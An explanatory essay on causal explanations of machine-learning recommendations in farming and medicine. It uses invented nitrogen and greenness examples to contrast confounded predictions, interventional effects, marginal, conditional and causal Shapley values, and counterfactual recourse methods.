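# Causal explanations of machine-learning recommendations

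## Predictions, recommendations and causes

Farm advisory software uses records of soil, weather and past harvests to give advice on when to sow, whether to spray and how much fertilizer to spread. Much of it relies on machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Doctors have similar tools for choosing treatments. Suppose a farmer gets advice to put more nitrogen on a wheat field and asks why. The answer could describe which recorded facts about the field raised or lowered the software's output, or it could describe what extra nitrogen does to wheat on that kind of soil. Many researchers want advisory systems to give the second kind of answer and to derive it from a causal model, a formal statement of what affects what. They expect farmers to find such answers easier to understand and better grounded in science.

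The case for causal explanations starts from the difference between predicting and recommending. "This field will yield 7 tonnes" is a prediction, and it is a good one if the harvest comes in near 7 tonnes, whatever the reason. A grain merchant booking storage needs nothing more. "Put on more nitrogen and the field will yield more" is a recommendation. It compares two harvests, one with the extra nitrogen and one without, and only one of them will happen. Prediction therefore leaves open the question that Sitokonstantinou (2026) poses in *Translating causal models into environmental practice*: "what would have happened if we acted differently?" Sitokonstantinou, of Wageningen University in the Netherlands, is a leading advocate of causal methods in agriculture.

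### Two hundred fields

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Of 200 wheat fields, half have fertile soil and half have poor soil. The farmers know which fields are poor and apply the high nitrogen rate mostly to those.

| | High nitrogen | Low nitrogen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertile soil | 20 fields, 9.0 t/ha | 80 fields, 8.5 t/ha | +0.5 |
| Poor soil | 80 fields, 6.0 t/ha | 20 fields, 5.0 t/ha | +1.0 |
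| Raw mean | 6.6 t/ha | 7.8 t/ha | −1.2 |
| Mean with half of each soil | 7.5 t/ha | 6.75 t/ha | +0.75 |

On fertile soil, yields are half a tonne per hectare higher at the high nitrogen rate, and on poor soil they are one tonne higher. Averaging these differences over the two equally common soils gives a gain of 0.75 tonnes per hectare. The raw means, which mix the two soils, are 1.2 tonnes per hectare lower at the high rate.

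Nitrogen raised yields in the high-nitrogen fields, but they still yielded less than the other group because most of them have poor soil. At the low rate, these 100 fields would have averaged 5.7 t/ha (20 fertile ones at 8.5, 80 poor ones at 5.0). The extra nitrogen raised the average to 6.6, a gain of 0.9, which is a little above 0.75 because poor soil responds more. Without it, they would have averaged 2.1 t/ha less than the other group, so the gain of 0.9 still left them 1.2 t/ha behind.

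The raw figures are still good for prediction. Someone who knows only that a field in this district got the high rate should guess 6.6 t/ha, because the field is probably a poor one. But that guess is not a reason to use less nitrogen.

### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows the assumptions behind the like-with-like comparison as a diagram of variables, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no loops. Here the arrows run from soil to nitrogen (farmers look at the land before they decide), from soil to yield, and from nitrogen to yield. Soil is a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if the action has no effect on the outcome.

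The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised the usual notation for acting on such a system. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, separates observing that a variable has a value from setting it to that value. Setting the treatment T to the value t from outside is an intervention, written do(T = t). In the graph, an intervention removes the arrows that run into T: if someone orders the high rate for every field, soil no longer has any say in the matter. With Y for yield and s for the type of soil, the two averages are

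- mean yield among fields observed at T = t: Σₛ E[Y | t, s] × P(s | t)
- mean yield under do(T = t): Σₛ E[Y | t, s] × P(s)

The sums use the same yields and differ only in their weights. For the high rate, the observational sum weights fertile and poor soil 20 to 80, their proportions among the fields where farmers used that rate, while the interventional sum weights them 50 to 50, their proportions in the district. The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between taking an action everywhere and taking it nowhere. In the example, it is 7.5 minus 6.75, or 0.75 t/ha.

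All of this depends on the direction of the arrows. If the rows of the same table instead showed whether the wheat was upright or had fallen over at harvest, the arrow would run from nitrogen to the row variable, because heavy nitrogen can make wheat fall over. Fallen wheat yields less, so this damage is part of nitrogen's effect. If nothing else separates the high-nitrogen fields from the low-nitrogen ones, the raw comparison is correct, and the high rate reduces yield by 1.2 t/ha. Comparing upright fields only with upright fields would hide the harm. The same eight numbers can therefore support opposite advice, depending on agronomic knowledge that the table doesn't include.

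Pearl makes the point in general terms for a graph of this shape. An arrow connects every pair of its variables, so the graph implies nothing that data could contradict, and the answer depends entirely on the assumptions. Larger graphs can be partly tested, because each missing arrow implies that some variables should be unrelated once others are held constant. Even so, Zapata Gonzalez (2026), in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, concedes that nobody can confirm in practice that a graph is exactly correct, and recommends drawing one anyway because decisions otherwise rest on unwritten assumptions. This is a good argument for drawing the graph, but a reason derived from it may still be false.

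A confounder may also be missing from the records. If nobody had tested the soil, the analyst would have only the raw means. *Principles of confounder selection* states that one can never be certain that confounding is absent in observational data.

An experiment avoids this problem by taking the choice away from the farmer. In the 49 field trials behind *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* (2026), the trial protocol fixed the nitrogen rates within blocks of each field, so a farmer's opinion of the soil did not affect them. Mean yield rose steeply at low rates and then barely changed. Advice to add nitrogen can therefore be sound at a low starting rate but waste money at a higher one, even on the same field. The labels "high" and "low" in the invented example don't capture this difference.

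The do-notation also assumes a well-defined action, but many real actions are vague. Sitokonstantinou gives the example of studies that evaluate digital advice to farmers and record "adoption of advice" as yes or no. In practice, farmers interpret the advice, follow part of it, or try it on a corner of the farm. Such a study estimates the effect of adoption as the analyst defined it, which may apply to few actual farmers.

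An average effect can also differ from the effect in a particular field. *Causal Effects of Winter Wheat on Soil Organic Carbon Under Climate Variability*, a 2025 study of 70,000 Lithuanian fields, estimates that rotations with winter wheat raise soil carbon by an average of 0.44 grams per kilogram, with much smaller gains in warmer and wetter regions. A farmer in a wet region would learn more from the field-specific effect, which is the average effect among fields that share measured characteristics. In the nitrogen example, this effect is 0.5 t/ha for fertile soil and 1.0 for poor soil, and no field has the district's average effect of 0.75.

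### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels. Questions of association are about what goes with what, such as whether high-nitrogen fields yield less. Questions of intervention are about what happens if we act, such as what yields will be if every field gets the high rate. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if we had acted differently, such as what a field that got the low rate and did badly would have yielded with the high one. Answering questions at each level requires information that the levels below it do not contain. In particular, passive observation alone never settles a question about intervention, however large the dataset. The 0.75 in the example came from observations and a graph together.

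Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give a medical case in which the treatment with the higher recorded recovery rate is the worse one to prescribe. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Younger patients recover more easily, but treatment 1 lowers the chance of recovery. Park and Lee don't specify by how much. If it lowers the recovery rate by 20 percentage points, the recorded rate is 25 per cent for patients on treatment 1 and zero for those on treatment 0. Yet 40 per cent of all patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, and only 20 per cent if everyone received treatment 1. Recording the patients' ages would not solve the problem, because no old patient received treatment 1, so the analyst cannot compare the two treatments within the same age group.

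Counterfactual questions demand the most. Take a poor field that got the low rate last year and yielded 4.6 t/ha, somewhat below the average of 5.0 for its kind. To say what the high rate would have done for it takes a structural causal model: a causal graph with an equation for each variable. On poor soil the equation might be

yield = 5.0 + 1.0 × N + U

where N is 1 for the high rate and 0 for the low one, and U stands for everything else about that field in that year. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, describes the standard calculation, which has three steps. Abduction works out from the record what U must have been (4.6 minus 5.0, so −0.4). Action sets N to 1. Prediction runs the equation again and gives 5.6 t/ha.

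The precise answer depends on the equation's assumption that every poor field gains exactly one tonne. The averages in the table would be the same if half the poor fields gained two tonnes and the rest gained nothing. Nobody can grow the same season twice on the same field to find out which happened, and Pearl notes that a controlled experiment does not remove this difficulty. So a farmer's question, "would more nitrogen have saved my crop?", is harder to answer than a question about the average effect. Sitokonstantinou's question, what would have happened if we had acted differently, also belongs to this level if taken literally, but much of causal machine learning in agriculture estimates averages over many fields.

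### Explaining the model and explaining the outcome

*How a Biologist is Reimagining Agriculture* (Duke Today, May 2026) describes a start-up that uses machine learning to help breed hardier cotton. In the article, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, says people sometimes want to know which variables are "important for a specific predictive model" and at other times which are "important in determining the outcome". Geneticists want the genes that cause an outcome, which may differ from the genes most useful for predicting it.

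An explanation of the model is an account of why a trained model gave a certain output, while an explanation of the outcome is an account of what produces a result in the world, such as a crop's yield. Both can be causal. Karimi correctly treats a trained neural network as a causal system, because changing an input changes the output. But the network is a different system from the field. Someone could train a model on the 200 fields with nitrogen as its only input. For a high-nitrogen field, it would forecast 6.6 t/ha, and an accurate explanation of the model would be that the high rate lowered the forecast. A farmer with such a field who mistook this for an explanation of the crop's yield would cut the nitrogen and lose 0.9 t/ha on average.

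Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that "by default, XAI explains the model, not the world". XAI, or explainable AI, is the research field that builds explanations for opaque models. One confusion the paper lists occurs when a method correctly finds what changes the model's output and its users assume that the same thing changes the outcome. Opacity does not cause this mistake. Zapata Gonzalez points out that even a model simple enough to read line by line, such as a linear equation, gives no causal understanding if someone fitted it only to predict.

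Some working systems move from explaining a model's predictions to recommending actions. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a study of rice growing in Japan, researchers gave a language model a list of variables and a chart of SHAP scores, which show how much each input contributed to a model's predictions. They asked it for recommendations for farmers. Over further rounds, the language model wrote code to extract more statistics and revised its advice. Some of that advice may well be good, but the SHAP chart doesn't show that it is, because the chart describes a trained model rather than the paddies.

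Rudin's own research illustrates how hard it is to get from explaining a model to explaining the outcome it predicts. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, observe that many different models often fit a dataset equally well, and that a variable one model depends on may hardly matter to another. Ideally, one would measure a variable's importance to the process that generated the data, but nobody knows that process. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, add the problem of unrecorded variables. In their data on loan defaults, the share of a borrower's credit accounts that carried a balance looked important when it was the only input, but the evidence for its importance disappeared once other facts about the borrower were included.

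Even if both problems were solved perfectly, importance in these studies would still mean how useful a feature is for prediction, not whether changing it would change the outcome. For example, leaf colour in early summer helps any good model forecast wheat yield because it reflects how much nitrogen the plant has. Changing the colour itself would not improve the yield, so it would be poor advice to a farmer.

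### What proponents claim

Much of the case for causal models in farm advice comes from a group around Sitokonstantinou. In *Causal Machine Learning for Sustainable Agroecosystems*, Sitokonstantinou, Díaz Salas-Porras and colleagues (2024) call predictive machine learning "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and propose combining it with causal inference to address this. In *Causal Machine Learning for Sustainable Agriculture*, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues (2025) repeat the criticism that machine learning often cannot explain how human or natural interventions affect yields, soil health or water use, and that it does not carry over reliably from one region to another. They argue that causal methods can estimate those effects and can also improve prediction by concentrating on relationships that stay stable.

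*Leveraging causality and explainability in digital agriculture* (Tsoumas, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) is about integrated pest management, which replaces routine spraying with monitoring, prevention and non-chemical control. Few farmers adopt it, because they doubt that it works. The researchers used the scientific literature to draw a causal graph for the cotton bollworm in Greece, with 15 variables that affect the size of the pest population, such as temperature, soil water, spraying and neighbouring crops. They propose to combine the graph with transparent predictions, advice for the current season and estimates of what a practice would do in a particular field. They say this would make farm management "more practical and trustworthy" and ease farmers' scepticism.

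Karimi goes further than any of them and argues that the true causal model is both necessary and sufficient for answering the questions of explainable AI as a whole. The argument is weaker than it sounds because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model implies, so much of the conclusion is already in the definition. Nobody has the true model of a wheat field, so the theorem is of little use to an adviser who must work with a doubtful one.

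Proponents tend to present the benefits of causal models together, but each needs its own evidence. One claimed benefit is that causal models explain the outcome more accurately. The nitrogen example shows that they can, if the causal graph is correct and the confounders are recorded.

Another argument for causal explanations is that people understand them better. Understanding an explanation means being able to draw correct conclusions from it, for instance about which other fields would gain from more nitrogen. Feeling that they understand is not enough, and Afroogh and colleagues cite research on people who overestimate how much an explanation has taught them.

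The remaining claim is about trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the system is right. A farmer relies on the system appropriately by following its advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Tsoumas and colleagues hope to overcome scepticism, which means increasing trust. That is a different goal from calibrated trust or appropriate reliance, because a farmer is right to be sceptical of bad pest advice. Trust is also a doubtful measure of success, since Afroogh and colleagues report that people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

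In the example of the 200 fields, the statement "Fields here that got more nitrogen yielded 1.2 tonnes less" is true of the records and easy to understand, but a farmer who acts on it loses money. "On soil like yours, the higher rate adds about a tonne" is just as easy to understand, but the farmer can't tell from the wording whether the analyst compared similar fields, or whether the "soil" column recorded something that the nitrogen had caused.

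## What feature attributions can and cannot explain

SHAP, which produced the scores in the Japanese rice study, is the best-known method of feature attribution. It divides the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction among the inputs. If a model forecasts 10 tonnes per hectare for one field and an average of 8 across all fields, SHAP might assign 1.5 of the extra tonnes to rainfall and 0.5 to soil. A reader who sees a chart of these scores beside a piece of advice could easily take it for a list of reasons for the harvest.

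The rule for dividing the gap comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's earnings among its members. They join one at a time, and each gets the amount by which the earnings rise when they join. Someone whose skills duplicate those of an earlier member adds little, so the order matters, and the rule averages over all possible orders. For the inputs of a model, the formula is

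φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the score of input i, n is the number of inputs, and S runs through every set of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The scores always add up to the whole gap. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists the three other conditions that, together with this one, uniquely determine the rule. An input that never changes v gets a score of zero, two inputs that always change v by the same amount get equal scores, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the individual models' scores.

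### Removing an input

None of this settles what v(S) is. A trained model can't run with blanks in its input, so "knowing only S" has to mean averaging the prediction over some range of values for everything else. Researchers disagree about which range. With f for the model, x_S for the known values and X for inputs that vary, the main options are:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The missing values come from the whole dataset, whatever the known values are.
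- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The missing values come from cases that share the known ones.
- Causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The missing inputs take the values they would have if someone set the known ones from outside.

A chart labelled "SHAP" doesn't show which of these the software used. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare 24 algorithms, which differ in how they remove inputs and in how they approximate a sum whose number of terms doubles with each added input. The term "interventional", which many papers use for the marginal version, adds to the confusion. It refers to the analyst changing the numbers that go into the program, not to anyone changing a field.

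### Nitrogen and greenness

An invented example with two inputs shows how far the versions can diverge. Nitrogen N, in kilograms per hectare, raises a greenness index G that a drone measures in early summer:

G = 0.5 + 0.005N, plus noise that averages zero

A model receives both numbers and predicts yield, in tonnes per hectare, as 2 + 8G. The formula leaves out nitrogen because greenness already provides the information needed for the prediction. The average field has N = 50 and G = 0.75, so the average prediction is 8. This field has N = 100 and G = 1.0, so its prediction is 10. Feature attribution divides the difference of 2 tonnes per hectare between nitrogen and greenness.

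| Known inputs | v, marginal | v, causal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Nitrogen only | 8 | 10 |
| Greenness only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The versions differ only in the second row. In the marginal version, learning that N = 100 leaves greenness at its overall average of 0.75, and the prediction stays at 8. In the causal version, setting N to 100 raises the expected greenness to 1.0 and the prediction to 10.

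Each input's score is its average contribution over the two possible orders. In the marginal version, nitrogen adds 8 − 8 = 0 if it comes first and 10 − 10 = 0 if it comes second, so it scores 0 and greenness scores 2. In the causal version, nitrogen adds 10 − 8 = 2 if it comes first and 10 − 10 = 0 if it comes second, so nitrogen and greenness each score 1. Frye and colleagues propose asymmetric Shapley values, which drop the equal treatment of inputs and average only over orders in which known causes precede their effects. Here, only the order with nitrogen first remains, so nitrogen scores 2 and greenness scores 0.

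The three sets of scores are all correct, but they answer different questions. The marginal scores show how the output changes if someone edits one number in the software and leaves the other alone, and editing the nitrogen figure changes nothing. The asymmetric scores show how much the expected prediction rises when the field gets 100 kg instead of an average dose and greenness can change in response, which is the full 2 tonnes. The symmetric causal scores average over the two orders. Nitrogen's score of 1 is therefore a share of credit, not the size of an effect. Even if the model were perfect, a farmer who read it as "the extra 50 kg added a tonne" would underestimate the effect by half (0.005 × 50 × 8 = 2).

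The differences become more useful when a field departs from the pattern. Suppose another field also got 100 kg but reached a greenness of only 0.9, so its prediction is 9.2. The marginal version gives greenness +1.2 and nitrogen 0, which makes the leaves look healthy. The asymmetric version gives nitrogen +2 and greenness −0.8, because the field is paler than its nitrogen should have made it. A farmer who sees this might want to check for disease or waterlogging.

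But none of these calculations tests the formula 2 + 8G itself. The slope of 8 describes how yield varies with greenness across the fields in the data. If good soil makes wheat greener and also raises yield in other ways, part of that slope is due to the soil, and greenness from nitrogen adds less than 8 tonnes per unit. Causal Shapley values would contain the same error. They explain the model's output in a better-informed way, because they use causal relations among the inputs, but they don't explain the yield itself.

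### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over the right version began with SHAP itself. Its inventors, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined it in 2017 with conditional averages but computed marginal ones, as an approximation that assumes independent inputs. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that marginal averages are correct and that the definition should not have used conditional ones. They treat the program as the causal system. Its inputs cause its output, and someone can change one input without changing the others, so the relations between the real-world features behind those inputs are irrelevant.

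The conditional version goes wrong in a very small example. A model returns its first input and ignores the second, and in the data the two inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, the conditional version gives the ignored input a score of ¼, half of the total, because knowing that input reveals the other. The marginal version gives it a score of zero.

Janzing and colleagues also report experiments, on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, in which the marginal scores came closer to the truth. These experiments support marginal scores less than they appear to, because the models were linear and the "truth" was defined as each input's coefficient times its distance from the mean. In the greenness example, that gives 8 × 0.25 = 2 for greenness and 0 × 50 = 0 for nitrogen, which are the marginal scores by definition. Someone who thinks nitrogen deserves credit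 for the greenness would reject this definition of the truth.

Frye and colleagues point out that marginal averaging creates cases that cannot exist. In their census data, it can produce a husband who has never married. In the wheat data, it would combine unfertilized plots with deep green leaves. The formula 2 + 8G can handle that combination, but a more flexible model could return almost anything for a kind of field absent from its training data, and the attribution scores would depend on those arbitrary outputs.

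In their own experiment, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The only ordering they gave the asymmetric method was that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary score but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts many of the later inputs that the network uses. This is useful to someone checking a model for discrimination. The method also allows the analyst to put immediate causes first, which would return nitrogen's score to zero in the wheat example. So whether the analyst favors root causes or immediate ones can shift all the credit, even when the graph stays the same.

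Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree with Frye and colleagues that the relations between real features matter, but prefer to put the causal knowledge into v and keep all the feature orders. They object mainly that asymmetric values are unstable. For example, if a model returns 1 when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is 1, each input scores ¼ for a prediction of 1. If the analyst then declares that the first input precedes the second, although neither influences the other, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and ½, while the causal scores stay at ¼.

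Heskes and colleagues also argue that causal scores match how people explain events, which is by contrasting them with what is normal. A model of bicycle hire in Washington predicted similar numbers for 10 October and 3 December 2012, both at about 13 degrees. The marginal scores gave nearly the same explanation for both days. The causal scores differed, since 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. The argument rests on psychological theory, and they leave it to future user studies to find out whether causal scores serve practitioners better.

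Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on the application. In one experiment, they trained a model on loan records and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-scoring features to the average, one at a time. Following the marginal scores lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than following the conditional ones, because conditional scores spread credit to features the model may not use. In another experiment, they used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response caused by 40 of the genes. Here the conditional scores ranked more of the true causes near the top. The model had picked a few genes from each correlated group, and spreading the credit raised the scores of some causal genes it had left out.

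This compromise is sensible, and the marginal version is the natural choice for explaining a particular model. But "true to the data" is too strong a description of the conditional version, which is true to the correlations. It did well on the genes because Chen and colleagues built a test in which genes caused the response and the response caused nothing. Farm records rarely fit that pattern, and they often include things that happened because the crop was good. The marginal scores also did about as well, in seconds of computing instead of six hours, when Chen and colleagues fitted a different kind of linear model that spreads weight among correlated genes.

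### What the causal versions need

The causal version needs at least part of a graph. Suppose the farmers in the example had measured greenness first and then given more nitrogen to the greener fields, and the records had come out the same. The arrow now runs from G to N, and setting N to 100 does not affect the leaves. The value v for nitrogen alone falls back to 8, and the causal scores change from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2. The conditional scores are 1 and 1 in both cases because they depend only on the records.

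Heskes and colleagues require only modest causal information from the analyst, who sorts the inputs into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the members of each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. In the bicycle example, they put the long-term trend first, then season, then all the weather variables together. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes both causal and asymmetric values from such an ordering. This makes the values easy to produce, and a chart that looks like a measurement can depend on an analyst's guess about confounding.

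Other variants need more causal knowledge. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) works with do-Shapley values, which measure effects on the outcome itself instead of on a model's output and require the analyst to supply a complete graph. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) gives credit to individual arrows in the graph, on the grounds that scoring whole variables hides the routes by which they act. A farmer might well want that detail, for example to separate nitrogen's effect through leaf growth from its effect through making the wheat fall over, but each scored arrow has to be correct.

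*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to avoid relying on an expert for the graph by computing it from the data with the PC algorithm, which finds variables that become unrelated once others are held constant. It then weights each input's score by the strength of its paths to the target. With data on only nitrogen and greenness, such tests cannot determine whether the scores should be 1 and 1 or 0 and 2.

Even when the causal graph is correct, causal scores do not show which features someone should change to get a different outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) considers a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. If a model predicts M from X and Y, changing Y cannot change M, because Y is an effect of M. Ordinary conditional SHAP gives Y a score of about 0.19. The causal version lowers this to 0.125, but not to zero, because the model uses Y.

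Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a related trap that can reverse the sign of a score. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and blood glucose follows the rule

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

with carbohydrates in the breakfast measured in grams and diabetes equal to 1 or 0. Breakfast has no influence on whether the patient has diabetes. Yet the same reading of 125 means very different things after different breakfasts. After 20 grams of carbohydrates, the probability of diabetes is about 96 per cent, and after 100 grams it is far below 1 per cent, because the breakfast accounts for the reading. A good model uses this, and SHAP duly reports that carbohydrates lower the predicted risk. As an explanation of the model that is accurate. As an explanation of the outcome it is absurd.

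In collider bias, two unrelated causes become correlated once we hold their common effect fixed. On a farm, for example, yellow leaves may come from a root disease or from a shortage of nitrogen, so yellow leaves on a well-fertilized field suggest disease. A model that diagnoses the disease from leaf colour and nitrogen will estimate a higher chance of disease when nitrogen is high, and its SHAP chart will seem to show that fertilizer causes the disease.

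Martin and Haufe find that the causal values of Heskes and colleagues still give the breakfast a negative score. They propose intervening on the other inputs while observing the one under study, replacing E[Y | Xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S] in the Shapley formula with E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]. With this change, the breakfast scores zero. In a second simulated example, ordinary SHAP made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes, and the new scores had the expected sign.

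The remedy assumes a known causal graph without hidden confounders, and it requires fitting two models for each pairing of an input with a set of other inputs. It also explains less than a farmer or patient might suppose. Blood glucose correctly keeps its positive score because it is informative about diabetes, but lowering the reading by skipping breakfast would not change the disease.

### SHAP plots in agronomy

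In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of SHAP's own documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn against reading SHAP scores as causal effects. They simulate a company that wants to know why customers renew their subscriptions. SHAP shows that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and encountering one has a negative effect, but people who need the product use it more and report more bugs. The advertising result is more dangerous because it looks plausible. Advertising has no effect on renewal in the simulation, but it ranks among the top three inputs because it is so closely correlated with usage and recent upgrades that the model uses it as a proxy for both.

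One input, the state of the economy, got a score that matched its true effect because it was independent of the other inputs and of everything unrecorded. Dillon and colleagues note that such independence is rare outside experiments. On farms, nitrogen rates would have it if a trial had randomized them, but hardly ever if farmers had chosen them after looking at the land.

*Explainable machine learning reveals diverse yield-determining factors among Thai rice farmer cohorts* (Suriyalaksh, Prommawin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what happens without such a check. The researchers collected records from 1,722 smallholders in one district, trained a model that explained about 54 per cent of the variation in yield, and ranked its 54 inputs with SHAP. The top three were the farmer's social network, rental costs at harvest and total harvesting expenses. A heavier crop plausibly costs more to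 cut and carry, so higher yields may well raise harvest costs rather than the other way round. The researchers had left total income out of the model because it was so closely correlated with yield, and the same caution would have excluded harvest costs.

The first-ranked input, the farmer's network, is harder to interpret. A network is a community of farmers who know one another. The researchers recruited through these communities, whose leaders also organized the follow-up sessions. Suriyalaksh and colleagues conclude that shared knowledge plays a key role in raising productivity. It may, but neighbours can also share a canal, a machinery contractor or a habit of rounding up their figures, and any of these would give the network a high score. The paper also sorts farmers into six groups by their SHAP values and suggests support tailored to each. A programme that paid for networking on this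 evidence would be assuming that one of several possible explanations is correct.

Other agronomy papers take the same step. *UniCrop* (2026) combines satellite, weather and soil data to predict rice yields. It finds that its SHAP patterns match what agronomists know, for instance that extreme heat goes with lower yields, and concludes that the inputs capture "meaningful environmental drivers rather than spurious correlations". Agreement with agronomic knowledge is a reasonable check for gross errors, but a confounded relationship can also have the expected sign. The estimated size of the effect, which a farmer needs to make a decision, may still be badly wrong.

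*MGIDI and Explainable Machine Learning for Multi-Trait Selection and Yield Drivers*, a study of rainfed bread wheat, credits SHAP with revealing "the mechanisms underlying yield formation". The trait SHAP ranks highest is grain weight per spike. Yield per hectare equals the number of spikes per hectare times the grain weight per spike, so the model has largely recovered this formula, and the ranking does not show a grower how to get heavier spikes.

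Small datasets can also make attributions ambiguous. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the Japanese rice study that passed a SHAP chart to a language model, used 66 yearly records from 28 fields on a single farm, with 37 inputs, 20 of them weather averages. On one farm over three years, the weather varies mainly between seasons and planting dates. A high score for temperature could therefore reflect anything else that changed from year to year, and the language model could not have learned this from the chart.

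Some studies interpret SHAP scores cautiously. *Soil function reshaping and crop yield driving mechanisms in saline-alkali soil* had only 36 plot-years, and its text treats the scores mainly as relative indicators under the conditions of that experiment, although a heading still calls them "yield drivers". A 2026 preprint on nitrogen in wheat and barley estimates the effect of nitrogen separately, by double machine learning, and uses SHAP only on the prediction models that this method needs. The caption under its SHAP plot explicitly warns readers not to take the scores as evidence of causal importance. The warning was justified, because an input labelled "Fertilizer" ranks second of 15 in the plot, while the study's estimate of nitrogen's average effect on yield has a 95 per cent interval that includes zero.

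The Thai ranking is still useful for inspecting the model. Nobody knows the harvesting cost until the harvest, so a model that depends on it cannot forecast yields in June, however well it scores on past records. Anyone planning such a forecast would quickly see this dependence in the SHAP chart but might miss it in the accuracy figures. The marginal version is the right one for this purpose because it gives an input a score only if the model uses it. The conditional version can be useful because it can also give a score to inputs the model doesn't use. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without body mass index, the conditional scores still gave the index some weight. An auditor could use this behaviour to look for a sensitive attribute that a model has picked up through correlated inputs.

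Farmers can take part in this kind of inspection. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Choudhury leading explainable AI project in agriculture* (2025) describes a project, led by Sruti Das Choudhury, that aims to recommend crops from about 50 facts about a field and show which of them influenced the recommendation most. Das Choudhury wants to check those explanations against what farmers already know. If an explanation shows that a recommendation depends mostly on a soil acidity reading, a grower who has limed the field since the sample was taken has a good reason to ignore the recommendation.

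## What-if explanations and the actions they suggest

Feature attributions divide a forecast among its inputs, but they don't show what would change it. A grower may learn that acid soil took half a tonne off the forecast and still not know how much less acid the soil would have to be for the forecast to reach 7 tonnes. A counterfactual explanation provides this information by stating which changes to the inputs would have changed the model's output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people who receive automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The bank doesn't have to disclose how its model works. The pest-management framework of Tsoumas and colleagues offers such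 explanations to farmers as advice.

### Searching for the smallest change

Almost any output would change if enough inputs changed, so the method looks for the smallest change that works. With x for the recorded inputs, f for the model and y for the desired output, Wachter and colleagues choose the alternative inputs c that minimize

loss(f(c), y) + distance(x, c)

The first term is large when the output is far from y, and the second grows as c moves away from the real case. The distance divides each numerical change by that input's typical spread in the data, so that changes in kilograms of nitrogen and points of acidity are on the same scale.

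The nearest alternative may be one that the person can't manage. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore propose DiCE, a method that produces several alternatives, c₁ to c_k, at once. It minimizes

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ distance(x, cᵢ) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, c_k)

where the analyst sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. For two alternatives at a distance d from each other, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches one as they move apart. The loss falls to zero once the output is safely past the decision threshold, because pushing for a near-certain yes would demand bigger changes from the applicant.

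A close alternative can still be absurd, such as a higher degree combined with a lower age. Researchers therefore require the alternative to be plausible, meaning that it resembles real cases, and actionable, meaning that the person can make the change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that an input may change even if a person can't control it directly. People can't set their own credit score, for example, but it changes when their savings do. Similarly, a farmer can't change rainfall but can choose the nitrogen rate, which in turn affects how green the leaves are. A method that holds greenness constant because the farmer can't set it will miscalculate the effect of nitrogen.

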